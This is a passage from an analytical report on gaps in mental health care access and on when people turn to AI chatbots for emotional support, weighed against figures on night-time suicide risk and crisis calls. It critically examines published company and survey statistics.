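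Becker's Behavioral Health lists state figures for July 2026 that add up to about 7,700 practitioners needed, 15 percent more than the same places needed in December. The increase of about a thousand looks more like the result of new or redrawn designations than a sudden loss of clinicians, because Florida alone accounts for 230 of it and Maryland's number nearly doubled.

The list also includes places that may no longer belong on it. HRSA updated its population and provider data in September 2025 and identified designations to withdraw. It has since given states more time to review these designations and will keep them on the list until it publishes a notice, due by July 2027.

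HRSA's rural breakdown for March 2024 shows why it matters whether one counts designations or people:

| Type of area | Share of designations | Share of people in shortage areas | Share of practitioners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 62% | 24% | 27% |
| Partly rural | 6% | 44% | 37% |
| Not rural | 32% | 32% | 35% |

Most shortage designations are rural because 77 percent of the rural ones are for single facilities. Many clinics, including some rural health clinics and all Indian health facilities, get a designation automatically under federal law. But most people in shortage areas don't live in wholly rural ones.

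Rural people are still much more likely to live in a shortage area. About half of rural Americans (28.9 million people) lived in wholly rural shortage areas, while about one in seven urban Americans (39.3 million) lived in non-rural ones. Including the partly rural areas would raise both shares. The Center for Health Care Strategies, a policy organisation, says that 96 percent of rural counties are at least partly designated as shortage areas.

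### Counties with nobody to see

Seventy percent of rural counties had no psychiatrist in 2019, and 45 percent had no psychologist in 2021 (Rosencrans, 2023, *Rural Behavioral Health Workforce*). The table lists these figures and 2021 figures for other professions alongside the WWAMI Rural Health Research Center's rates for 2025.

| Profession | Rural counties with none | Urban counties with none | Per 100,000 rural people | Per 100,000 urban people |
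|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | 70% | 27% | 5.7 | 20.0 |
| Psychiatric nurse practitioner | 69% | 31% | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Psychologist | 45% | 16% | 15.9 | 43.1 |
| Social worker | 22% | 5% | 68.6 | 124.3 |
| Counsellor | 18% | 5% | 90.9 | 153.4 |

The share of rural counties without a psychiatrist has barely changed since 1995, when it was 72 percent. Other mental health professions have spread to more rural counties. For example, the share with no counsellor fell from 26 percent in 2014 to 18 percent in 2021.

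For someone who wants to talk once a week, counsellors and social workers matter more than psychiatrists, who are mainly needed for prescriptions and severe illness. A rural county without a psychiatrist may still have someone to talk to, since more than four in five rural counties have at least one counsellor, although this broad category includes school and pastoral counsellors. Care is harder to find for children. In 2025, 65 percent of rural counties had no clinician specialising in young people's mental health, according to the Rural Health Research Gateway's *The Distribution of the Youth Behavioral Health Workforce* (2026).

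County figures can mislead in other ways. Rural Howard County in west Texas has 42.2 psychiatrists per 100,000 people, twice the urban average. But it has a state psychiatric hospital, whose psychiatrists presumably spend most of their time on inpatients. Conversely, someone in a county with no psychologist may live ten minutes from one across the county line.

### Waits, and how many people feel they lack care

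Having a provider nearby doesn't help much if the provider is full. Six in ten psychologists do not take new patients, and the average wait for mental health and addiction services is 48 days, according to figures that HRSA cites. Both figures are national, so the problem is not limited to rural areas.

HRSA also cites a large federal survey from 2024. About 62 million adults had a mental illness in the past year, and 29.5 million of them had no treatment. But only 6.1 million of those untreated adults, roughly one in five, thought they needed it.

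That group is small compared with the 10 percent of adults, or about 27 million people, who use chatbots for support according to Pew. Even if all 6.1 million used chatbots this way, they would make up less than a quarter of those users. The comparison leaves out people whose treatment is not enough, such as Ruth at 2 a.m., and people who are unhappy but not ill, so it can't set an upper limit on the access gap. But it does suggest that most users are unlikely to be mentally ill people who want treatment and get none.

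### Remote appointments

A video appointment removes the drive, and in principle it could remove most of the rural disadvantage. If every American psychiatrist worked remotely and divided their time evenly across the population, rural areas would go from 5.7 to 17.7 psychiatrists per 100,000 people, while urban areas would drop only from 20.0 to 17.7, because so few Americans live in rural areas. But this would not create more appointments, so the average wait would stay the same.

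It is hard to say how much of this has happened. The American Psychiatric Nurses Association's *The State of The Psychiatric-Mental Health Nursing Workforce* (2025) reports a survey in which 41 percent of psychiatric registered nurses provided remote care, and three-quarters of those had rural patients. So about three in ten of these nurses reach some rural patients remotely. But a nurse who takes one such call a month counts the same as one who does nothing else, and most of these nurses work in hospitals and do not prescribe.

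The official shortage figures don't show whether remote care eases rural shortages either. Providers are assigned to counties by practice address, so a psychiatrist in Seattle who treats a Montana rancher by video probably isn't counted in the rancher's county. HRSA says only that remote care may help.

State rules also make it harder to treat patients across state lines, because states differ in what they allow each profession to do. Remote therapy would let Denise search her whole state instead of just her county, but she would still need a therapist who takes her Medicaid plan and has an opening.

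The Rural Health Research Gateway names uneven broadband as a barrier to remote care for rural children. Video needs a fast, steady connection in both directions, while a typed conversation with a chatbot uses very little data and can continue even if the connection drops every few minutes. Someone in a place with a weak signal might therefore be able to use ChatGPT but not see a therapist by video, and this is where one would most expect a chatbot to fill a gap. Where there is no signal at all, neither works, though a therapist can still phone a landline.

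### Whether rural people use chatbots more for support

The RAND survey of young people found no difference between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas, but it had too few rural respondents to rule out a large one. No 2026 survey of adults seems to report how many rural adults use chatbots for emotional support. Pew could probably calculate this from its February survey. About one in six Americans lives in a rural area, so the sample should include some 800 rural adults, enough to estimate their use to within two or three percentage points.

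Simply comparing rural adults with all adults would still slightly understate any effect of poor access to care, because rural people are older and older people use chatbots for support less. If 17 percent of rural adults were under 30, 29 percent were 30 to 49, 26 percent were 50 to 64 and 28 percent were 65 or over, Pew's rates for each age group would predict that 8.8 percent use chatbots for support, compared with 10 percent of all adults. A rural rate of 10 percent would therefore be slightly higher than age alone predicts.

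### Messages from "hospital deserts"

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives the figure most likely to be quoted about rural use: over four weeks in late 2025, ChatGPT received an average of more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from American "hospital deserts". OpenAI defines these as places more than a 30-minute drive from a general medical or children's hospital.

This is very weak evidence about emotional support, because the messages cover every health topic, from rashes to insurance claims. Distance to a hospital is also a poor guide to distance from a therapist, since many towns have a small hospital but no psychologist. OpenAI gives neither the national total nor the number of people who live in these places, so we can't tell from the 580,000 figure whether people there use ChatGPT more than people elsewhere.

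OpenAI's figures are also inconsistent as labelled. Its state counts of messages from deserts "in a sample month" add up to about 555,000, but 580,000 a week would be more than 2.3 million a month.

A second list, with Wyoming first at 4.15 percent, probably ranks states by the share of their own healthcare messages that came from deserts. OpenAI describes the percentages as each state's share of all desert messages, but they add up to only 46 percent, and Wyoming's 3,308 messages are 0.6 percent of the total. If the percentages are shares of each state's own messages, Wyoming would rank first because so much of it is far from a hospital.

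If that reading is right, dividing each state's desert messages by its percentage gives the total that OpenAI left out.

| State | Desert messages | Percentage listed | Implied health messages in the whole state | Per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 3,308 | 4.15% | 80,000 | 14 |
| Montana | 5,332 | 3.20% | 167,000 | 15 |
| Oregon | 54,660 | 3.40% | 1.6 million | 38 |
| Texas | 43,337 | 0.34% | 12.7 million | 41 |
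| California | 31,974 | 0.16% | 20.0 million | 51 |

The implied total across all states with any desert messages is about 125 million. OpenAI says there are billions of healthcare messages a week worldwide, and 125 million a month would be an implausibly small US share, which suggests that "month" is the mistake. The state list probably covers a single week, in which case it agrees well with the 580,000.

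Hospital deserts would then account for less than half a percent of American healthcare messages, about the share we would expect if 1.5 million people lived in them and used ChatGPT like everyone else. Almost certainly, more people than that live over half an hour from a hospital, so people there probably send fewer health messages per person than other Americans. The rural states of Wyoming and Montana likewise send less than a third as many per resident as California.

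This reading depends on a guess about a mislabelled list, and it concerns health in general. Older populations and lower overall use of ChatGPT could explain the pattern. If OpenAI located users by their internet addresses, some of the messages counted as Oregon's may also have come from people elsewhere whose traffic passes through data centres there. Still, OpenAI's own numbers are not evidence that people far from hospitals use ChatGPT unusually often, though the company presents the figure as a sign that ChatGPT helps close rural gaps in care.

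### Britain, where care is free and slow

NHS treatment is free to the patient, so in Britain the effects of waiting can be studied separately from those of price. In England, adults with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. The service has long aimed to start treatment within six weeks for 75 percent of patients and within 18 weeks for 95 percent. A first session counts as a start, so a patient can be seen within the target time and then wait again for the second session. In 2021, NHS England proposed a four-week target for children's mental health services, which had no comparable general target at the time.

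Waiting for care can itself do harm. Mind, a mental health charity for England and Wales, reports that more than one in three people got worse while waiting for an appointment with a family doctor or a charity. Thirty percent of those waiting said they had to find support elsewhere. Some of them may well have used ChatGPT, but "elsewhere" could also mean a private therapist or a relative.

*Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a survey report by the charity Mental Health UK, found that 37 percent of British adults had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 24 percent, or about 9 percent of all adults, gave long waits for support as a reason. The same share cited discomfort discussing their mental health with friends or family, and 41 percent cited ease of access.

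Mental Health UK's chief executive says that people often turn to AI because services are overstretched. A quarter of users gave waiting times as a reason. The share who turned to AI because of overstretched services may be higher, since someone who gave up on a six-month queue might have chosen "ease of access". But someone who never considered therapy and had a phone in their hand might have chosen it too. Depending on the overlap, between 41 and 65 percent of users gave at least one of the two reasons.

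In KFF's American poll, 18 percent of people who used AI for health said a major reason was having no regular provider or appointment, and 19 percent said a major reason was cost. The British figure of 24 percent isn't strictly comparable, because that question covered only mental health and wasn't limited to major reasons. But it suggests that a good part of the access gap remains when care is free, because people still have to wait for it.

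Waiting times explain less in comparisons between countries. Health Tech World's *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (2026) describes a Bournemouth University survey of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries, in which 41 percent of British respondents said they would be happy to use AI for counselling. The researchers suggested that waits for mental health services might be a reason. But the figure for all 35 countries was 61 percent, so Britons were much less willing than average despite long NHS waits. Many of the other countries may have even less care to offer, but attitudes to AI also vary a lot between countries, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

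## At what hours people write to chatbots about their feelings

The price of therapy and the waiting lists for it don't change with the time of day, but almost no therapists are available at 3 a.m. If people turn to chatbots because clinics are closed, emotional conversations should be more common in the evening and at night. AI companies have the logs to check this, but their published figures are easy to misread because "more at night" can mean several things.

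### Numbers, shares and habits

It can refer to the number of emotional conversations in an hour, or to their share of all conversations in that hour. It can also refer to the share of one person's conversations that fall at night, whatever they are about. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot has the following traffic on one day (the numbers are invented):

| | 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. | 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. |
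|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Emotional conversations | 3,000 | 600 |
| Emotional share | 3% | 6% |

The share of conversations that are emotional doubles at night, while the number of emotional conversations drops by four-fifths. A similar pattern is likely in practice, because most people are asleep then. In *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk*, participants' phone use fell after 11 p.m. and was lowest at about 4 a.m.

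Someone deciding how many people should staff a night service needs the number of emotional conversations at each hour. The share of all conversations that are emotional is more useful for describing the people awake at that hour, since a high share at 2 a.m. suggests that people writing then are more troubled than those writing in the afternoon.

Another measure is a person's own night-time share, the percentage of their conversations that take place at night. Suppose Ruth, who wrote to ChatGPT at 2 a.m. about her brother, has 40 conversations in a month, six of them between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Her night-time share is 15 percent, regardless of how many of those six were about her feelings.

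### Seven in ten health conversations

Seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, according to the same January 2026 OpenAI report that gave the "hospital deserts" count. The report defines clinic hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time. OpenAI takes the figure as a sign that people want information "when facilities are closed". *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of OpenAI policy proposals, repeats it to support the claim that for many users care is "far away, unavailable after hours, or difficult to navigate".

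Seven in ten of OpenAI's health conversations fall outside clinic hours, but clinics are closed most of the time. A clinic that opens from 8 to 5 every day is closed for 62.5 percent of the week. One that also closes at weekends is open for 45 of the week's 168 hours and closed for 73 percent of them, so conversations spread randomly over the week would fall outside its hours slightly more often than OpenAI's do.

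A fairer comparison leaves out eight hours a night for sleep. That leaves 16 waking hours, nine during clinic hours and seven outside them.

| If conversations were spread evenly over | Outside 8 to 5, weekends counted like weekdays | Outside 8 to 5, weekends counted as closed |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 hours | 62.5% | 73% |
| 16 waking hours | 44% | 60% |

OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats weekends, so it isn't clear which column applies. The 70 percent figure is far above 44 percent but only modestly above 60 percent.

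Even the waking-hours figures assume that people are as free to type at 11 a.m. as at 8 p.m. Many adults are at work at 11, and some, such as cashiers, can't stop to ask ChatGPT a health question. Free time makes a visible difference among children. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, used data from a parental monitoring app to measure when 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 typed into AI apps. Those who used such apps averaged 0.71 minutes in the seven school hours of a weekday and 1.24 minutes in the seven hours after school, or 75 percent more. Presumably a good part of this difference is due to homework and hardly any to clinics being closed.

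The health figure needs a baseline, the share of all American ChatGPT conversations that fall outside 8 to 5, which OpenAI could easily calculate. If 70 percent of conversations about recipes and holidays also happen outside those hours, the health figure only reflects when people have time to chat. If the share for other topics is 55 percent, closed clinics become a plausible explanation for the difference, although people may also prefer to ask about a rash at home.

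It is also unclear what OpenAI counted. Its report refers to conversations, but Chengpeng Mou, the company's head of business finance, referred to seven in ten *messages* in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. A night-time conversation of 40 messages counts once if OpenAI counted conversations and 40 times if it counted messages. Neither the report nor the statement gives a separate figure for emotional support.

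### Half a million Copilot conversations

Microsoft separates emotional conversations from other health conversations in *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026). The study covers more than 500,000 health conversations that people had with Copilot, the company's chatbot, in January 2026. It excludes business and educational accounts. The sample is global, with around 22 percent of the conversations coming from the United States and about 45 percent in English.

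Software removed names, addresses and other identifying details, and a language model then wrote a short English summary of each conversation. No researcher read the original conversations. A classifier gave every conversation one general topic, and the researchers took a random sample of those under "Health and Fitness". A second classifier sorted this sample into 12 categories by what the user wanted. One category, "emotional wellbeing", covers coping strategies, stress management and behavioural health practices. Clinical scientists labelled some conversations by hand as a check and report that their labels agreed with the classifier's.

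The share of emotional wellbeing rose over the day, according to Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, in *Health Check*, Microsoft's summary of the study:

| Time of day | Emotional wellbeing, as a share of health conversations |
|---|---|
| Morning and daytime | 3.4% |
| Evening | 4.3% |
| Night | 5.2% |

The share of conversations about feelings was about one and a half times as high at night as during the day. Questions about symptoms also made up a larger share of conversations at night.

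These figures are shares of health conversations, so they don't show that people have more emotional conversations at night. The hourly number would be higher at night than in the daytime only if the hourly total of health conversations stayed above 65 percent of its daytime level (3.4 ÷ 5.2). That could easily be true at 10 p.m. but is unlikely at 3 a.m., and the summary doesn't say which hours count as "night."

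Many of the conversations in the category seem to seek information or advice rather than comfort. The largest group, 30.5 percent, was about understanding one's own emotional or behavioural problems. Another 13.4 percent asked for routines to manage stress and build resilience, and 11.5 percent were about helping a child, friend or relative. Only 12.2 percent, or roughly one in 200 health conversations, sought support for a current emotional difficulty. Microsoft doesn't break these groups down by hour, so the night-time rise could come from people in distress or from people reading about attention deficit disorder.

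The health sample probably also misses many emotional conversations. Microsoft gave each conversation only one general topic, and the other topics include "Relationships" and "Personal Growth and Wellness", which covers mental health. A conversation about a break-up, or even about panic attacks, may therefore not be in the health sample. The pattern might be stronger or weaker in those conversations.

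### More phones at night

Copilot users have health conversations mostly on computers during the day and mostly on phones at night, and emotional wellbeing is 75 percent more common as a topic on phones. Its overall share would therefore rise at night even if its share on each device stayed the same at every hour.

As a guess, phones account for 40 percent of health conversations by day and 70 percent at night. If the emotional share of these conversations is 1.75 times as high on phones as on computers, the shift to phones would raise the overall emotional share by about 17 percent. The actual rise was 53 percent, so the change of device would explain about a third of it. To explain all of it, phones would need to go from less than a fifth of conversations by day to all of them at night. Some of the increase therefore very likely comes from people writing about their feelings more at night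 than they do by day on the same device.

On computers, academic research makes up a growing share of health conversations through the day, especially after work and school. But across all devices combined, its share falls in the evening and at night, presumably because so many people have moved to their phones.

### Why the share might rise

Costa-Gomes and colleagues give three possible reasons for the evening rise. Earlier research found that negative mood increases over the day and peaks in the evening. People may also have more time then to think about their lives. And with fewer professionals available, some people may ask Copilot what they would otherwise ask a clinician.

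Only the third reason is a gap in care. If people feel worse at 10 p.m., or have a quiet moment then, they would write more about their feelings at that hour even if clinics were open. Microsoft's summary leaves out mood and free time, and suggests that people turn to AI when they can't easily reach a clinician, a pharmacist, or friends and family.

Comparing Saturday and Wednesday afternoons in the logs could help separate these reasons. Most clinics are closed on Saturday afternoon, but it isn't late and few people are tired. If the emotional share were the same on both afternoons, closed clinics would look like a weak explanation. A higher share on Saturday would be harder to interpret, because people also have more free time at weekends.

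The global sample makes the third reason harder to assess as well. More than three-quarters of the conversations came from outside the United States, from countries with very different health systems, and Microsoft hasn't compared the evening rise in places where night-time care is easy to get with the rise in places where it isn't. The study also covers only January, when New Year's resolutions may add fitness questions and so lower the share of conversations about feelings.

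### What people ask late at night, by rank

An earlier Microsoft study covers far more conversations but gives less precise results, because it ranks the topics for each hour instead of publishing their shares. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations on every topic from January to September 2025. Health was the top topic on phones at every hour. "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the ranking during the night and stayed high until dawn. "Personal Growth and Wellness", which includes mental health, entered the top ten on computers at night in June but not in July.

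A topic's rank doesn't show how many people were asking about it. If programming drops from 500 conversations an hour in the daytime to 100 at night, while philosophy drops from 300 to 200, philosophy overtakes programming even though both fell. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* reports that philosophical questions "increase" late at night, which may be wrong if it means their number. A mental health topic that makes the top ten in one month and misses it in the next is also weak evidence of a regular night-time habit.

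### ChatGPT histories and depression

The Copilot studies don't show whether the people who write at night are unwell. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) has data on both when people write and their depressive symptoms. The University of Pennsylvania researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people, 187,093 conversations in all. The same people completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. The researchers recruited them in spring 2026 in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed to have had a ChatGPT account for at least a month and to use it at least weekly.

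About a quarter of them scored 10 or more, which marks moderate or worse symptoms.

| | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 571 | 195 |
| Conversations per person (median) | 106 | 101 |
| Share of conversations between 23:00 and 04:59 | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Share about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Share about interpersonal problems | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Share about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |

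The shares are averages that count each participant equally, so a few people with thousands of conversations don't dominate. A language model, GPT-4o mini, assigned the topics, and the researchers describe its labels as exploratory and unvalidated. The night-time figures come from the time of each conversation, so they don't depend on those labels.

The difference in night-time use remained after adjusting for traits such as age, gender and how much people used ChatGPT, at 4.6 percentage points (interval roughly 2.5 to 6.7). It also appeared in conversations from the two weeks before the survey, the period the PHQ-8 covers (14.5 percent compared with 9.4 percent).

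The difference between individuals is not large, however. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with more symptoms would have the higher night-time share only about 60 percent of the time. Someone who used ChatGPT evenly around the clock would have 25 percent of their conversations in this six-hour window. Both groups were well below that, and even the participants with more symptoms had only 14 percent.

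The night-time share also includes conversations on every topic. Mental health took up 2.6 percentage points more of the conversations in the higher-scoring group, while night-time use was 4.5 points higher. Even if all the extra mental health conversations took place at night, they would account for little more than half of the difference. Extra conversations about interpersonal problems and loneliness could make up the rest, but only if few of them were also counted as mental health and most of the extra conversations fell within the same six hours. More likely, people with depressive symptoms also use ChatGPT more at night for ordinary things.

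Insomnia could explain this even if people aren't looking for support. One of the eight PHQ-8 items is about trouble sleeping, so lying awake itself can raise a person's score. It also makes her more likely to have her phone in her hand at 1 a.m. Sehgal and colleagues list insomnia as a possible explanation, along with anxious rumination, loneliness, caring for others, shift work and differences in daily routine. A nurse on night shifts may sleep badly, feel low and write to ChatGPT on her 3 a.m. break while surrounded by colleagues. The study also can't rule out that late-night chatting worsens sleep and mood.

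Night-time conversations about mental health may be rather rare even in this group. A typical participant with a score of 10 or more had about 100 conversations over 11 months. At the group's average of 5.7 percent, around six of these would be about mental health. If those six were spread over the day like the others, about one would fall between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., but it could be two or three if people are more likely to discuss mental health at night. The researchers could calculate the actual number because they have the topic and time of every conversation.

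### Teenagers after 10 p.m.

Much of the worry about chatbots at night is about teenagers. In *Chatbots Are in Our Kids' Beds (Literally)*, a post from the documentary project Screenagers, a boy describes going to ChatGPT at around 2 a.m. because it lets him vent. The post, written by a doctor, acknowledges that there is little data on how often this happens.

In the best measurements, by Maheux and colleagues, 12.5 percent of the young people sampled used an AI app at least once between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. from September 2024 to April 2025, compared with 25.5 percent after school. The night-time figure was 16.4 percent for those aged 13 and 14 and 22.2 percent for those aged 15 to 17. A single use during those seven months was enough to count, and 10 p.m. isn't very late for a 17-year-old. But the children's parents had all installed a monitoring app and may be stricter than most about phones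 at bedtime. Chatbot use has also grown a lot since then.

The study measured time but not content. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same app, sorted what 3,363 young people typed into 11 themes, including emotional support. It combined everything a child typed into one app on one day, so a message at 4 p.m. and another at midnight count together. Days with emotional support had some of the highest word counts, behind only violence and sexual or romantic role-play, but it is unknown whether those words were typed at bedtime. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, calls for studies that measure AI use separately at bedtime, at weekends and in school hours.

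### An estimate for the whole day

No company seems to have published the number of emotional conversations by hour, but we can make a rough estimate by combining the Pennsylvania and Microsoft figures. Across all 766 ChatGPT users, about 10.8 percent of conversations fell between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Suppose that health conversations on Copilot follow the same pattern and that the rest are spread evenly over the other 18 hours. Suppose too that Microsoft's "evening" runs from 5 p.m. to 11 p.m. and its "night" from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. Then 10,000 health conversations would divide up like this:

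| Hours | Health conversations | Emotional share | Emotional conversations | Emotional conversations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m. to 8 a.m. | 1,490 | 3.4% | 51 | 17 |
| 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 4,460 | 3.4% | 152 | 17 |
| 5 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 2,970 | 4.3% | 128 | 21 |
| 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | 1,080 | 5.2% | 56 | 9 |
| All day | 10,000 | 3.9% | 387 | 16 |

An estimate that combines data from two chatbots and two groups of users puts about a third of emotional conversations in the evening, the busiest time, and about one in seven between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. The hourly number during those night hours is roughly half the daytime number. The estimate surely overcounts conversations before 8 a.m., but night would be busier than daytime only if people used Copilot far more in the small hours than the Pennsylvania participants used ChatGPT.

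OpenAI gave no baseline for conversations on all topics, but we can estimate one from the same assumptions. About 55 percent of all conversations would fall outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., or 68 percent if weekends count as closed and are as busy as weekdays. So if OpenAI counted weekends as closed, the seven in ten it reported for health conversations is about what we would expect for any topic. If it didn't, health conversations on ChatGPT may be concentrated in the evening, or all conversations may be.

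An estimated 61 percent of emotional conversations take place outside clinic hours, or 72 percent if clinics are counted as closed at weekends. These figures are only four to six points higher than for health conversations as a whole. If the emotional share had stayed at its daytime level of 3.4 percent, there would have been 340 emotional conversations instead of 387. The evening and night-time rise therefore accounts for about an eighth of them, and closed services are only one of several explanations for the rise. Lack of access to care could still account for more than an eighth, because people who write at noon may also be unable to get care, and closed clinics may increase health conversations of every kind in the evening.

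"After hours" also covers very different situations. At 7 p.m. most clinics have closed, but friends are awake and some therapists still have appointments. At 3 a.m. there are few people to call. Conversations at that hour may be important even if there aren't many, because suicide risk peaks at night, according to research cited in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025).

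## Distress at night, and what human help is open then

In the United States, people awake at night die by suicide at a much higher rate than people awake during the day. Suicides are still most frequent around noon and least frequent at night, because few people are awake at night. Someone awake at 3 a.m. is very unlikely to die by suicide that night, but a person who writes to a chatbot or phones a friend at that hour is more likely to be in danger than someone who does so at 3 p.m.

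### Allowing for who is awake

*Risk for Suicide and Homicide Peaks at Night* (Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed American figures. It uses data on 78,647 suicides between 2003 and 2017 from a federal database that covered six states at first and 35 by the end. Its data on who was awake come from the American Time Use Survey, in which a national sample of adults report what they did over 24 hours, including when they slept.

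The study compared the number of deaths in each hour with the estimated share of people awake then. The table makes the same comparison for four six-hour blocks. The deaths in the table are from the study, but the shares awake are rough guesses.

| Hours | Suicides | Share of people awake (guess) | Suicides per percentage point awake | Compared with the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m. to 11 a.m. | 18,062 | 65% | 278 | 1.1 times |
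| 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 24,573 | 95% | 259 | 1 |
| 5 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 21,179 | 90% | 235 | 0.9 times |
| 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | 14,833 | 15% | 989 | 3.8 times |

Only 19 percent of the deaths were at night, but they came from a very small group of people who were awake.

The researchers did the same calculation hour by hour. They matched deaths to the sleeping habits of people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and adjusted for traits such as military service and earlier suicide attempts. The risk peaked at 3 a.m. at 5.2 times the 24-hour average (interval 4.74 to 5.70). The paper reports this as "520% greater", but 5.2 times the average is 420% greater.

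An earlier study, Perlis and colleagues' *Nocturnal Wakefulness as a Previously Unrecognized Risk Factor for Suicide*, used data from the same two sources for 2003 to 2010. After the correction, an average hour between midnight and 6 a.m. accounted for 10.3 percent of the day's risk, compared with 2.2 percent for an average hour in the rest of the day. The later study includes the deaths from those years, so it is more an extension than an independent check.

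Studies of other populations provide better checks. Tubbs and colleagues cite an Australian study that also found a higher risk of suicide at night. The review *Utilizing digital predictive biomarkers to identify Veteran suicide risk* reports that more American veterans died by suicide between midnight and 3 a.m. than would be expected from the number awake.

The night-time excess is largest among the young. Of the people aged 15 to 24 in the 2024 study, 26 percent died between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 12 percent of those aged 75 and over. Young people stay up later, but even after the correction for wakefulness, the relative risk at about 4 a.m. was three times as high for those aged 15 to 24 as for those aged 45 to 54. Young adults are also the most likely to use chatbots for support.

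### Why the night might be dangerous

The main theory, named after the review *The Mind After Midnight*, is that being awake when the body expects to sleep makes people more likely to act on impulse. Tubbs and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Mood is at its worst during the night. Lack of sleep weakens the parts of the brain that plan ahead and restrain impulses, and these are still maturing in people under 25. Friends and family are asleep, and services are closed.

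Only the last of these reasons is a gap in care. If tiredness and low mood were the only causes, the risk would be higher at night even with every clinic open.

Alcohol is also a factor. Among people with a blood alcohol result, 46 percent of those who died at night were at or above 80 milligrams per decilitre, the drink-driving limit in most states. The figure for afternoon deaths was 20 percent. But about half of all the deaths had no result, and coroners may test more often when they suspect drinking.

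Depression and anxiety keep people up, so the small group awake at 3 a.m. includes unusually many people who would be at risk at any time. The 2024 paper acknowledges that using the general population's sleep patterns may distort its results for this reason. *Nocturnal and Morning Wakefulness Are Differentially Associated With Suicidal Ideation* (Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) linked being awake at night to suicidal thoughts in a study of 10,166 Americans.

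The size of the distortion depends on how much more often people at risk are awake. Suppose that 6 percent of the public is awake at 3 a.m. but 18 percent of people at risk of suicide are. The correction would have divided by a third of the right number, and the true ratio would be about 1.7 instead of 5.2. If people at risk were five times as likely as others to be awake, almost none of the excess would remain. A threefold difference seems plausible for people with severe insomnia, so the 5.2 ratio is weak evidence that the night itself raises the risk.

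Homicide was even more concentrated at night, peaking at eight times the average at 2 a.m. The researchers see this as a sign that being awake at night is a shared cause. It could equally reflect selection, since people who are out at 2 a.m. are not a random sample of the population.

Studies that follow the same people over time give somewhat better evidence. In *Suicidal Ideation, Cognitive Control, and Sleep in Veterans*, a pilot study, 32 veterans in a residential treatment facility kept diaries of when their suicidal urges were strongest. They named most of the hours from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. more often than expected, and the hours from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. less often. More time awake at night was also associated with slightly stronger urges. Staff were presumably nearby, so a lack of services probably doesn't explain the veterans' nighttime urges.

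*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* looked at what young people typed into their phones. In both groups studied, an entry was most likely to contain suicide-related language between midnight and 6 a.m. This is a share of the entries typed in those hours, so most of the entries with such language may still have been typed at other times.

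People awake at 3 a.m. are at higher risk than people awake at 3 p.m., either because being awake at night is harmful or because people already in danger are awake more at night. The cause matters little for planning a night service. It matters more for prevention, because helping people sleep would save lives only if being awake at night is itself harmful.

### When people contact crisis services

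Suicides are only a small part of the distress that crisis services deal with. The best hourly figures on people seeking help come from northern England. *Patterns and characteristics of ‘calls of despair’* reports how many calls about suicidal thoughts the Yorkshire Ambulance Service received in each three-hour block of the week. The counts total about 20,000.

| Time of call | Calls about suicidal thoughts | Share |
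|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 2,412 | 12% |
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 1,350 | 7% |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 1,070 | 5% |
| 9 a.m. to noon | 2,110 | 11% |
| Noon to 3 p.m. | 2,708 | 14% |
| 3 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 3,267 | 16% |
| 6 p.m. to 9 p.m. | 3,560 | 18% |
| 9 p.m. to midnight | 3,518 | 18% |

Calls are most frequent in the evening, as emotional conversations with chatbots seem to be. But there were more calls between midnight and 3 a.m., when most people in Yorkshire are asleep, than between 9 a.m. and noon, when nearly all are awake.

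The study's table also allows a comparison of weekdays and weekends, which nobody seems to have published for chatbots. Ambulance calls between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. over the whole study period totalled about 1,240 for the average weekday, and about 950 each for Saturday and Sunday. If people called mainly because ordinary services were closed, the weekend totals should be higher. Clinics worried about a patient may have made some of the weekday calls, which would inflate the weekday figure, but the difference is still some evidence against closed clinics as the main reason for these calls.

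Between midnight and 6 a.m., there were more calls at the weekend, with 679 on Sundays and 436 on Wednesdays. Clinics are closed at those hours on both days, so closures can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is Saturday night drinking, since the ambulance service's drug and alcohol calls also rose at weekends.

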